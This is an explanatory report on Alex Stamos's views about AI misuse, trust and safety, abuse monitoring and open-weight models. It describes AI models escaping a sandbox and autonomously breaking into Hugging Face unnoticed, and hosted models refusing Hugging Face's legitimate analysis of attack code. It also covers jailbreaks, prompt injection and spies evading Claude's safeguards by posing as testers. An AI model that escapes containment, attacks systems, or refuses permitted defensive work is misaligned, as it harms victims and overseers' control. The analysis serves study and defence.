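# Alex Stamos on open-weight models, AI misuse and trust and safety

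## Who Alex Stamos is and how he separates abuse from hacking

Alex Stamos is a computer security executive who ran security at Yahoo and Facebook and founded the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of online services. Since September 2026 he has been chief information security officer of Cognition, the company that makes the AI coding agent Devin. He also teaches at Stanford, including a course on trust and safety, the study of how people use technology platforms to harm one another and what companies can do about it. Much of what he says about AI models is easier to follow with some knowledge of trust and safety.

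He began in conventional computer security, as an engineer and then as founder of iSEC Partners, a firm that helped other companies build secure systems. At Yahoo he led a project with Google to encrypt email from end to end, and he clashed in public with the director of the US National Security Agency over police access to private messages, as Fortune (2015) reported when he moved to Facebook. His title at Facebook was chief security officer, but his team handled safety risks to the 2.5 billion people who used its services as well as information security risks to the company, according to Stanford PACS's *Alex Stamos*. HumanX's *Alex Stamos*, a conference biography, credits him with building Facebook's first counter-terrorism capability and leading its response to foreign disinformation. His work after Facebook included the Observatory, which did some of the first research on AI and child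 safety, and what Stanford University's *Alex Stamos* describes as the first college computer science course on trust and safety.

His last three employers, SentinelOne, Corridor and Cognition, all sell security or AI products. SentinelOne, a security vendor, bought his consulting firm, the Krebs Stamos Group, in November 2023 and later made him head of its own security, according to SecurityWeek's *Alex Stamos Named CISO at SentinelOne*. Its announcement of the appointment calls the company a leader in "AI-powered security". In August 2025 he joined Corridor, a startup that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in software. He had also invested his own money in it, as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) noted. Cognition's main product, Devin, writes code, but the company also promotes it for security work. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* puts the company's annualised revenue at $492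 million and advertises that the Brazilian bank Itaú fixes 70% of its security vulnerabilities automatically with Devin.

These interests matter more for some of his claims than for others. When he joined Cognition, he wrote that attackers will run freely downloadable models at almost no cost while defenders cannot afford retail prices for the best ones, and that the core of the security problem is therefore partly economic. Constantin (2026), in *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’*, reported the argument along with Cognition's plans for security tools that most companies could afford. The diagnosis may well be right, but it also describes a market his employer wants to serve. His distinction between abuse and hacking predates these interests, and he has no obvious product to sell based on it. After he left Facebook, he told a Stanford audience that "if you build technology, it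 will be misused", in a lecture that Stanford News covered.

### Models, weights and exploits

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and one that offers users a product built on the model is a deployer. A bank that uses another company's model in its customer-service chat is only a deployer. OpenAI is both, because it trains the models in ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT.

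With a hosted model, the weights stay on a company's servers, and users send requests and get answers back. The company can keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer in June 2026 to comply with a US export order that barred foreigners from using them. Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, interviewed Stamos, then Corridor's chief product officer, about the order a few days later.

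An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify on their own hardware. Stamos's example in the interview was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai had released that day. He said it was far too large for a normal home computer but cheap to use through any of several providers. It is still an open-weight model when a provider runs it for paying customers, so a customer turned away by one provider can use the same weights elsewhere.

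Any large modern program contains hundreds or thousands of bugs, as Schneier on Security's *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2019) explains. In computer security, the bugs that affect security are called vulnerabilities. Some vulnerabilities give an attacker who knows about them a way to attack the system, and code that takes advantage of one is called an exploit. One vulnerability often gets an attacker only part of the way in, so a serious attack may need an exploit chain, which is working code that combines vulnerabilities into a complete attack.

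Finding a flaw is much less than building an exploit chain, and the June dispute was partly about that difference. Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models in its cloud, had found ways past one of Fable's safeguards. Stamos told Hendrix that Amazon's testers got Fable to find individual flaws and write short demonstration exploits. They did not claim to have got it to build full exploit chains, which he said Mythos does especially well.

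### Correct use that causes harm

Between 2019 and 2025, Stamos and Shelby Grossman wrote a public draft of *Fighting the Forever War*, the textbook for his Stanford course, with contributions from Riana Pfefferkorn. *Fighting the Forever War* defines information security as the study of how people break computer systems and force them to act outside their original design. Abuse, by contrast, is "the technically correct use of the products we build to cause harm", such as hate speech, harassment, disinformation and the sexual abuse of children.

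They illustrate the difference between hacking and abuse with two incidents at an imaginary social network. In the first, a hacker breaks in and extracts private user data from the database server, violating a control and making the system do something its engineers never intended. In the second, someone sends a cruel message, which the network stores accurately and displays correctly to its target. Every component has worked, so a security engineer has nothing to patch.

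Stamos dealt with a real case of abuse at Facebook. In September 2017, a company blog post under his name announced that Facebook had found hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 in advertising from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, around the 2016 US election. The wider Russian campaign did involve hacking, but not of Facebook. The trolls opened accounts, posed as Americans and organised pressure groups around heated political topics. Stamos and colleagues write that in doing so, the trolls used Facebook exactly as its designers intended.

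He gives abuse its own name because of how much of it there is. He arrived at Yahoo, and then at Facebook, expecting to spend most of his time on break-ins, but came to believe that the vast majority of bad things that happen to people online involve no security failure and no interesting technical problem. He draws this as a pyramid with abuse as its huge base and all of information security as a small triangle at the tip. Inside that triangle, weak passwords and badly managed accounts take up the most room. Above them come unpatched software, configuration mistakes and old, well-known flaws. Zero-days, which are new vulnerabilities with no patch yet, get the topmost pixel.

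Stamos bases the pyramid on his experience, not a dataset, and presents the proportions of the inner triangle as his own estimate. Stamos and colleagues say the lack of quantitative measurements of harm is one of the things that make the whole field difficult. They acknowledge that a security failure can be grave, as when a virus shuts down a hospital's network, but argue that such harm usually reaches people indirectly, after several steps by the attacker, while abuse often hurts its victim at once. His proportions are easy to believe for Yahoo and Facebook, which connect enormous numbers of people who can then be cruel to one another. It is less clear that they apply to a model used mainly for writing software.

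Stamos's later remarks give a reason to expect growth in the rare, expensive attacks at the very top of his triangle. In the June 2026 interview, he said that AI models had become better than humans at finding bugs during 2025, and far cheaper. He told Hendrix that someone who knows only a little about security can now point a model at an obscure piece of open-source software, find perhaps ten bugs and narrow them down to one or two critical ones. If he is right, these attacks are becoming more common and less expensive. Abuse could still be the larger problem, but the triangle dates from a time when good exploits were scarce.

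The distinction also affects how a company responds. Security engineers can fix the flaw that a hacker used. To stop abuse, a company has to decide which uses it will not tolerate, find the people responsible and remove them, and each step sacrifices some privacy or free expression. Stamos and colleagues point out that most techniques for doing this depend on the platform being able to see the abuse. They are writing about encrypted messages, but visibility matters just as much for a model that runs on a stranger's computer.

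### Four AI cases

The draft states that it does not fully reflect the role of AI. The sorting of AI cases that follows applies the draft's definition but does not come from the draft, and Stamos has not endorsed it.

The clearest case is a user who asks a model for an exploit and gets one. Stamos said that Mythos will do this on request. This fits his definition of abuse because the model is meant to write code. He also argues that a model cannot write secure code unless it can find the flaws in its own code, so the developer had to build the ability that the attacker uses. Something similar seems to have happened in July 2025. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered Russian malware that used a language model to automate parts of an attack. The malware's targets faced ordinary hacking,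 but nobody needed to hack the language model. The definition therefore works here as long as one says which system it applies to. The same is true of the Russian campaign of 2016, which included hacking but did not involve hacking Facebook.

Hijacking an AI assistant with hidden text in a web page counts as hacking rather than abuse. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a page that contains an invisible instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, an outsider has made it do something neither its designers nor its user wanted, which is close to the textbook's account of a break-in. Security engineers call this prompt injection. InfoQ's *Virtual panel* places the most destructive attacks on AI systems at boundaries where untrusted input meets the system's instructions, as it does here.

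Prompt injection resembles other hacking more in its outcome than in its mechanism. In a traditional injection attack, a program inserts a stranger's input into its code and runs it without checking it properly, a mistake programmers can correct. An assistant that obeys a hidden sentence is reading text and following instructions, as its developer trained it to do. *Securing AI's Front Lines*, a paper from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, adds that a model can answer the same input differently from one time to the next, so a defence that worked once may not work again. Prompt injection is still hacking by Stamos's definition, but there is no faulty line of code that someone can fix.

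A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into doing something it would otherwise refuse, is much harder to classify as abuse or hacking. It resembles hacking because the refusal is a deliberate control, and getting around it makes the model do what the developer tried to prevent. But the user may have only typed ordinary sentences, and any harm comes from a correct answer.

The Fable dispute shows how awkward this distinction can be. Stamos complained that Amazon's testers had bypassed a protection that other models do not have. He said that Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would write full exploit chains without refusing. If a criminal got the same working exploit from Fable by trickery and from Opus 4.8 by asking, a strict reading of the definition would make the first hacking and the second abuse, even though the criminal, the code and the victim were the same. The label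 would depend on where each developer put a barrier rather than on how much harm was done.

An example in the draft suggests a better answer. Stamos and colleagues imagine a child exploitation ring on a video platform that registers a dozen accounts from one mobile device, using different phone numbers, and so evades the platform's fake-account detector. Although the ring has defeated a safety control, the trust and safety staff handle the whole case. They trace the accounts, report the ring, disable everything it posted and then improve the detector. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak is abuse with some evasion added, and the developer should look for the person behind it as well as fix the safeguard. The strict definition does not quite support this reading, but Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, would probably run the investigation this way.

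In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in what Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) called an accidental hack. The incident fits neither of Stamos's categories because it had no malicious user. For Hugging Face it was a break-in like any other, but on OpenAI's side nobody had used the models to cause harm and no outsider had hijacked them. Both categories involve a person who wants something bad to happen, whether a hacker or a troll, and the textbook's preface describes the whole problem as misuse "by bad actors".

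When Stamos joined Cognition, he cited the summer's attacks by AI models that had escaped from US labs, but Constantin reports that he did so as part of a warning about what human attackers will do with AI. Attacks by escaped models and attacks by people using AI need different remedies. A company can ban a customer who asks for ransomware, but searching customer accounts would not have found the culprit for the attack on Hugging Face.

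## What AI labs can learn from Facebook about misuse

### The 2017 disclosure

On 6 September 2017, Facebook disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and Pages had spent roughly $100,000 on 3,000 advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017. In the announcement, Stamos (2017) wrote that they "likely operated out of Russia" but did not name the Internet Research Agency. The accounts and Pages reached as many as 126 million Americans, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian government-connected Internet Research Agency runs extensive social media influence campaign*.

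Hours before the news broke, Stamos briefed the audit committee of Facebook's board, which oversaw risk. One director, Erskine Bowles, asked whether Stamos's team had found everything. Stamos and colleagues recount that he said it probably had not, and that much more government propaganda could be in Facebook's data. The FBI had given no help. No other company had discussed similar findings, even privately, so he had nothing to compare his own with. Bowles was angry that the board was only now hearing about a six-month investigation.

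The announcement shows how much the total depended on where the team looked. After tracing the connected accounts, the team searched separately for political ads with even a weak sign of Russian origin, such as a US internet address combined with Russian language settings. Stamos reported that this search found about 2,200 more ads, bought for about $50,000, some of which may not have broken any rules.

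Stamos does not present the story as advice to AI labs, but some of it easily applies to them. A lab should look for state-backed users without waiting for a government to point them out. It should also publish what it finds, so that other companies know what to search for. Where publication would reveal too much, it can share the details privately. One complaint in the textbook's preface is that new companies keep meeting problems that older ones dealt with decades ago, and in 2017 even the largest platforms were not sharing what they knew about state-backed misuse.

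### How a trust and safety team works

Stamos teaches the life cycle of an abuse problem through SnickSnack, the imaginary platform with the child exploitation ring. The cycle starts before launch, when a manager proposes a new video feature and safety staff ask how known kinds of abusers would use it. They write enforcement guidelines, train reviewers and start building a classifier, a program that sorts harmful material from harmless. After launch, users file large numbers of reports, and only about 5% of those about possible child exploitation are correct.

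A manager checking a random sample of posts discovers the ring after noticing a dozen accounts using the same phrases in similar locations. Once the ring is gone, the staff treat the case as a failure of their own process and revise both the enforcement guidelines and the fake-account detector.

Stamos also wants companies to use sampling as one way to measure abuse. He and his colleagues want companies to know how much abuse there is, how efficiently they fight it and how badly it hurts people. User reports are a poor measure, partly because abuse often harms people who don't use the product.

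In *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety*, a lecture for his Stanford course, Stamos (2026) also gives the standard formulas for judging a classifier. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive items that the classifier flags. He defines prevalence as the share of all items that are abusive and got past the system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 90 of those and 1,000 innocent ones. Recall is 90%, but precision is only about 8%, so eleven of every twelve flagged sessions are innocent. The classifier misses ten malicious sessions, so prevalence is ten in a million. To calculate recall or prevalence, the lab has to know that there were 100 malicious sessions, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average. Sampling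 therefore works well for common abuse but badly for a handful of state hackers, whom the lab has to look for directly.

Stamos decides which harms to work on first by combining their severity, their prevalence and the product's responsibility for them. Facebook once used a grid that plotted harm to the victim against the product's responsibility. Terrorism would exist without Facebook, but sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) depends almost entirely on products like it.

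This example, which is not from Stamos, shows how the criteria might apply to AI. Suppose only one lab's model can build exploit chains, and the lab scores each type of misuse from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Exploit chains might get 5 for severity, 1 for prevalence and 5 for responsibility, a total of 11. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, might get 2 for severity, 5 for prevalence and only 2 for responsibility, because criminals wrote them long before they had chatbots. That totals 9, so the lab should start with exploit chains. If a rival then releases a model that builds exploit chains just as well, their responsibility score might fall to 2. Their total would drop to 8, putting phishing first, even though an exploit chain would do as much damage as before.

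Stamos adds the criteria up on his slide, which can also rank a common nuisance above a rare catastrophe. He seems aware of this, because he tells students in the same lecture to ask whether their metrics will account for rare, important failures. Prevalence is the least useful of the three criteria for AI labs, because they worry about attacks that have never happened.

### Monitoring at an AI lab

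Abuse monitoring means examining the logs and accounts of a hosted service to find people who use it to do harm. The lab keeps users' requests and the model's answers for some period. Automated systems search them for suspicious patterns, and investigators read the flagged sessions and work out which accounts are connected. The lab then bans the accounts, warns victims and the authorities where it can, and updates its classifiers. Anthropic used both automated systems and investigators to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

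The first step reduces users' privacy. Paid users of Anthropic's earlier models could opt out of data retention, but Anthropic made 30 days of retention compulsory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic promised to delete the data afterwards and not to train on it. It concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the policy has real drawbacks with customers.

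AI labs were hiring for trust and safety early on. In 2023, Stamos discussed the misuse of language models, among other things, on a Lawfare panel with Dave Willner, then head of trust and safety at OpenAI. By April 2026, he could cite published cases. In the KQED radio interview *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026), he said that threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI build on earlier ones from Facebook and Google, and that they show advanced attackers using AI to break into networks and explore them.

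The newest, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has case studies from seven areas of harm. Anthropic passed intelligence to the authorities and other companies where it thought that appropriate. The report is a poor source on how common misuse is. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by WDBO, that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. The figure of 832 has a similar limit, since it covers only the accounts Anthropic caught.

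Stamos also said on KQED that monitoring deters attackers. He said that using a leading hosted model for an attack is risky because it leaves logs that law enforcement can get.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A case from the previous autumn tests both the monitoring and the deterrence. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

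The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually exposed them. Stamos's course teaches students to look at actors, behaviour and content separately. Here the behaviour was suspicious even though the content of a single request was not, so a filter that read one request at a time would have had much less evidence.

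Detection came too late for some victims. The attackers had already stolen data, and there is evidence that they had handed lasting access to other teams. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It does not give a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group had been active. Banning a Claude account does not remove a back door from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims mattered as much as the bans.

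Anthropic notified industry partners and published its report in November, so other companies were better off than Facebook had been in 2017. But the public report contains no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that another lab could search for in its own logs. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If the same people had accounts elsewhere, other companies would have needed privately shared information to find them.

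The logs did not deter this group. A hacker working for a government has little to fear from foreign police as long as he stays at home. The publicity did not deter everyone either. Anthropic's September 2026 cases had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), and CyberScoop reported that they included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. We cannot tell from threat reports how many attackers stayed away, so Stamos may still be right about ordinary criminals within reach of the police. Monitoring can interrupt and expose a state's operation, but there is little sign that it deters states.

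### Fable 5 and Amazon's test

Since monitoring can come too late, labs also try to stop dangerous requests before the model answers. They test these defences by red teaming, in which people attack or misuse a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Before Fable 5's launch, the US and British governments, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours red teaming it. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

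Stamos told Hendrix that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from the same base model, but that Anthropic retrained Fable to refuse offensive work. It also put a classifier in front of Fable to examine each request and cut off malicious ones. He called the classifier much "dumber" than the model, which should make it harder to trick. The large model interprets a user's intent, so a clever user can mislead it, as the spies of 2025 did by claiming to be testing defences.

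According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting low precision in return for high recall. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Some of its earlier models evidently had a weaker version of this protection, which qualifies Stamos's complaint that other models lack it.

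Amazon's researchers got past this classifier. They did not produce an exploit chain or a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic reported that their result included demonstration code for only one vulnerability. Anthropic also said that every other model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed Amazon's report, also described a modest result. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she described test scripts that someone could develop into demonstration code, and output useful for finding vulnerabilities.

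Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the classifier was supposed to block, and Stamos objected that no written standard settled this. SnickSnack, by contrast, wrote its enforcement guidelines before launch. Stamos told Hendrix that a reasonable back and forth over an undefined standard had turned into a "huge brouhaha", which ended with the US government's order against both models. He acknowledged that Anthropic's own documentation described what Fable should and should not do, but neither Amazon nor the government had agreed to that description.

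Anthropic published a much more detailed list after Fable's return in July. The classifier should always block ransomware and other malware. It should also block requests to write exploits, which security professionals do for legitimate reasons, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is low-risk, and Anthropic says it allows many such requests but still blocks a large fraction. The classifier should allow ordinary debugging.

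The same document contains a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of its measures is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, which is close to Stamos's criterion of the product's own responsibility. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond those tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of other factors. Amazon's result would probably get that rating, but Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and other companies have not yet agreed on it. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but, by the company's own account, interrupts harmless coding work more often than before.

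### Where the comparison with Facebook is weak

AI labs have to find nearly all requests for exploits, and similar abuse, without the help of user reports. Someone who receives a cruel message on Facebook can report it, but when someone asks a model for an exploit, the only person present is the user, who is unlikely to report it. The hospital that the user attacks a week later may never learn that a model was involved. Stamos distrusts user reports, but they at least give a platform somewhere to start.

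Sometimes, though, the victim is the user. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts worried about harmful relationships with chatbots. A person who has become attached to a chatbot sees the whole conversation but may not see anything to report.

Kelley and colleagues brought together 43 trust and safety experts in five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. Most of the research team worked at Google, which hosted the workshops in its offices. Participants said generative AI was increasing the volume of harmful material faster than they could handle. One child-safety expert described workloads growing by as much as a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. The workshops ended before the espionage campaign, so they are better evidence about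 AI-made content than about models that carry out attacks.

Some of the older tools do not work on newly generated images. Platforms find known child abuse images by matching their hashes, or digital fingerprints, but a new image has no known hash. Stamos calls this a measurement crisis. He notes that the US clearinghouse for such material received 6,835 reports of AI-generated images in 2024 and 440,419 in the first half of 2025. These figures count reports rather than victims or distinct images, so some of the increase may reflect changes in who reports and how. Sharing information between platforms and labs may matter more than sharing among social networks did, because a platform can't see the session that produced an image and a lab doesn't know where the image went.

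AI labs have one advantage that Facebook lacked. They can restrict the most dangerous version of a product to customers they have vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, while a social network for billions of people has to let nearly everyone in. It is less certain that labs will keep paying for the rest of their work against misuse. Stamos told his students in April 2026 that many executives see trust and safety as a cost centre, and that the large platforms had gutted their teams in 2024 and 2025. Meta had moved 700 staff to work on the growth of Reels, its short-video product, while refusing to hire for child protection.

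## Why he thinks safeguards fail on open-weight models

Abuse monitoring only works if the attacker's requests pass through a company's servers. Stamos expects criminals to move to models that no company is watching. He made this argument piece by piece in interviews and articles between April and September 2026. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves logs that police can obtain.
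2. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no such logs. These models also have fewer safeguards, and anyone can retrain them.
3. Open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted models at finding vulnerabilities.
4. Criminals will choose a cheap model that leaves no evidence once it is good enough for the job.
5. Ransomware gangs will therefore soon find and exploit new vulnerabilities cheaply and unseen.

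### What happens to the safeguards

Suppose Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5. The classifier is a separate program, so anyone running the model at home could leave the classifier out. Fable's trained refusals would come with the weights, but a user could weaken them by training the model further on examples of the answers it is supposed to withhold. Anthropic also couldn't cut that user off by closing an account, because running the model wouldn't require one.

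It also would not be able to fix a weakness for every user at once, as it did after Amazon's test. A developer of open-weight models can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one.

In 2023, David Thiel of Stamos's Stanford Internet Observatory, with Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff of the child-safety organisation Thorn, documented this problem with image models. Their paper, *Generative ML and CSAM*, described how offenders adapted open models to make child abuse images. That December, Thiel reported more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. He recommended that, where feasible, distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. People had been downloading these models for over a year by then.

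Whether the claim about logs holds depends on where the model runs. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 875 transcript* (2026), Stamos imagined an attacker with several Nvidia 5090 gaming cards who plays Call of Duty and then sets the same machine to look for bugs. But GLM-5.2 is too large for such a machine. A 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 700 billion weights, to take a round number, needs 350 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, so it would take eleven cards just to hold the weights.

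A ransomware gang could afford eleven cards. It could also rent a server, which would leave billing records but not necessarily a record of what the model did. But if it paid a provider to run the model, its requests would again pass through a company's computers. The open-weight models closest to the frontier are therefore the hardest to use in complete secrecy.

### His forecasts and the measured gap

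When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, Stamos said there were "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. He expected that every ransomware actor would then be able to find and use bugs without leaving traces for the police, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Two weeks later he told KQED that the leading hosted models were six to twelve months ahead. In June he told Hendrix that within a year Chinese open-weight models would be "way past mythos".

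The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open-weight and hosted models at four to seven months in July 2026. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Adding these gaps to the dates of two hosted models roughly shows when open-weight models should have matched each one. One is Opus 4.5, the model with which Stamos thinks AI probably drew level with the best human bug finders.

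| Gap | Whose estimate | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) matched by | Mythos Preview (April 2026) matched by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | UK institute, low end | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| 6 months | Stamos in early April; Epoch AI, low end | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| 7 months | Both institutes, high end | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| 12 months | Stamos on KQED, high end | November 2026 | April 2027 |

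Both institutes' figures give a date of June 2026 at the latest for Opus 4.5, and other evidence supports this. GLM-5.2 came out that month, and Stamos put it within a few percentage points of the newer Opus 4.8 on several coding tests, though nobody had yet published tests of its security skills. In May, Lawfare had reported on "Finding Zero-Days With Any Model", a blog post by Niels Provos, a former Google engineer. Provos used older commercial and open-weight models inside a harness, a program that organises a model's work. A good harness can make up for some of a model's weakness, so attackers' abilities may differ less than their models' do.

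It is less clear whether open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's October figure implies that they had reached the level hosted models were at between about mid-March and mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the middle of that period. But Anthropic described it as a "step change", and a model that jumps ahead of the trend may take longer to match than an average gap suggests. Mythos Preview was also especially strong at building exploit chains, while Stamos's forecast was about finding bugs.

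The six-month forecast was about right if it meant that open-weight models would reach the level of April's hosted models. It was wrong if it meant that they would match the best hosted models available by then, because those had kept improving and Epoch AI still found a gap in October. Twelve months now looks too long for reaching the level of Opus 4.5. It would be too early to rule out twelve months for Mythos Preview, even if the institutes' averages are correct.

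Which reading matters more depends on what defenders do with their head start. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to Mythos Preview, along with $100 million in usage credits, to find and fix flaws before criminals had a similar model. Stamos told Platformer that, on an optimistic view, the number of flaws to fix is huge but finite. An open-weight model that reached the Mythos level in October would find far fewer flaws than Mythos did in April, at least in patched software. On his pessimistic view, each new model will reveal new kinds of flaws. By June he doubted that patching alone would be enough on either view.

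### Black October

A wave of serious vulnerabilities and break-ins came in October 2026, when the six months in his forecast ended. The worst flaw was in PHP, a language that many websites run on. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an attacker could use it to take over the computer behind any website with an unpatched version. The wave appears to fit his forecast, but the researchers who reported the PHP flaw found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted OpenAI model.

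Later events support Stamos better. Dan Lorenc, whose company later shipped early fixes, learned one Friday that something was coming in PHP, and his team independently found the flaw that night. An attacker who gets a hint, or can compare a program before and after a patch, has a much easier job than the original discoverer and may not need the best model. Stamos had warned in September that "Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday", referring to the day Microsoft publishes its monthly fixes. If he is right, being six months behind may not hold criminals back much.

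On the Decoder podcast in November, Stamos discussed the October attacks. According to a summary in *L'IA a bouleversé la cybersécurité* (2026), an AI-written French digest from Le Fil IA, he described a break-in at the AI provider Fireworks. Attackers used access keys stolen there to get into the coding company Cursor, and a malicious plugin then reached about 5,000 companies. Stolen keys are an old problem and belong near the bottom of his security triangle. He expects a "dark age" while defenders adapt, but he is not pessimistic about the long term.

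Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise in October, but also thought that the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", since more people were patching the internet. This wave of patching is good evidence that AI has made vulnerabilities easier to find, but much weaker evidence that criminals are using open-weight models to find them.

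### Which models criminals use

Stamos told TWiT in June that most attackers were "probably using open weight models", to save money and to keep logs away from the FBI and Western intelligence agencies, but he said it was hard to tell.

Many of the published cases involve hosted models. The Chinese spies of 2025 used Claude, although they had good reason to avoid an American company's logs. SentinelLABS, the research arm of Stamos's former employer SentinelOne, reported in 2025 on malware that sent its requests to OpenAI's GPT-4. That November, Google's threat intelligence group described Russian malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team had discovered in July. It used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The attackers could have downloaded the model, but their malware reached it through Hugging Face's hosted service.

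These cases are bound to overrepresent hosted models, because a gang that runs a model on its own computers will not appear in any lab's threat report. Investigators might find the model if they seize the computer, but otherwise they have to guess from the attack itself. The published record shows that plenty of attackers still accept the risk of logs, but it can't be used to count those who don't.

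Criminals can also use other people's hardware. In January 2026, researchers warned that hackers could easily take over computers running open models outside the big platforms' guardrails, according to MEXC's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (2026). That would solve part of the hardware problem by giving a gang free computing power, and it would leave any logs on a stranger's machine. The warning was about what criminals could do, not how many had done it.

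### The cost to attackers and defenders

In September, Stamos argued that attackers will run open-weight models for almost nothing while defenders pay retail prices. He wrote that defenders also have decades of old code to fix. Constantin reports that Stamos gave a public school district and a small community bank as examples of defenders with no chance. By contrast, Stamos told Hendrix that the security company Palo Alto Networks had spent something like a million dollars having Mythos search its code.

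The school district can download the same model as the criminal, but it has to check more programs. As an invented example, suppose the district depends on 200 programs, and one in twenty has a flaw that a model can find. A criminal who spends $10 on electricity and hardware for each program needs to check about 20 to find one flaw, which costs about $200. The district has to check all 200. If it used a hosted model at $500 per program, it would spend $100,000, or about 500 times as much.

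If the district switched to the criminal's model, its bill would fall to $2,000. That would remove most of the difference, but the district would still pay ten times as much as the criminal before repairing anything. Repairs may cost more than that, because someone has to test each fix and install it without breaking the district's systems. Stamos is right that defenders have the more expensive job, but the retail price of frontier models is only part of the reason. That price also gives defenders a reason to want good open-weight models too.

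### The Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights their best example, because it showed that a company can keep a model on its own servers and still not be watching it. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI then acknowledged that the attacker was a combination of its own models, running with reduced refusals for an evaluation (Hendrix, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, 2026). The models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days (Perrigo, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, 2026).

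Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the attack, but hosted models refused, so the company turned to GLM-5.2. The refusals are understandable because an investigator has to show the model attack code and ask what it does, and a classifier that sees only the request may be unable to tell the investigator from the attacker. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* treats the episode as a reversal of the idea that closed models protect people from open ones. A security editor at the SANS Institute, a training organisation, called such refusals "a huge problem" and expected more defenders to rely on local open-weight models.

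The episode shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them, but not that releasing such a model to everyone makes the world safer, because a criminal can also ask GLM-5.2 to explain attack code. Labs could instead check customers' identities and give trusted defenders fewer restrictions. The SANS editor expected the most advanced models to come under something like banks' know-your-customer rules. Defenders would have to complete those checks before an attack, and many small organisations will not have thought of applying.

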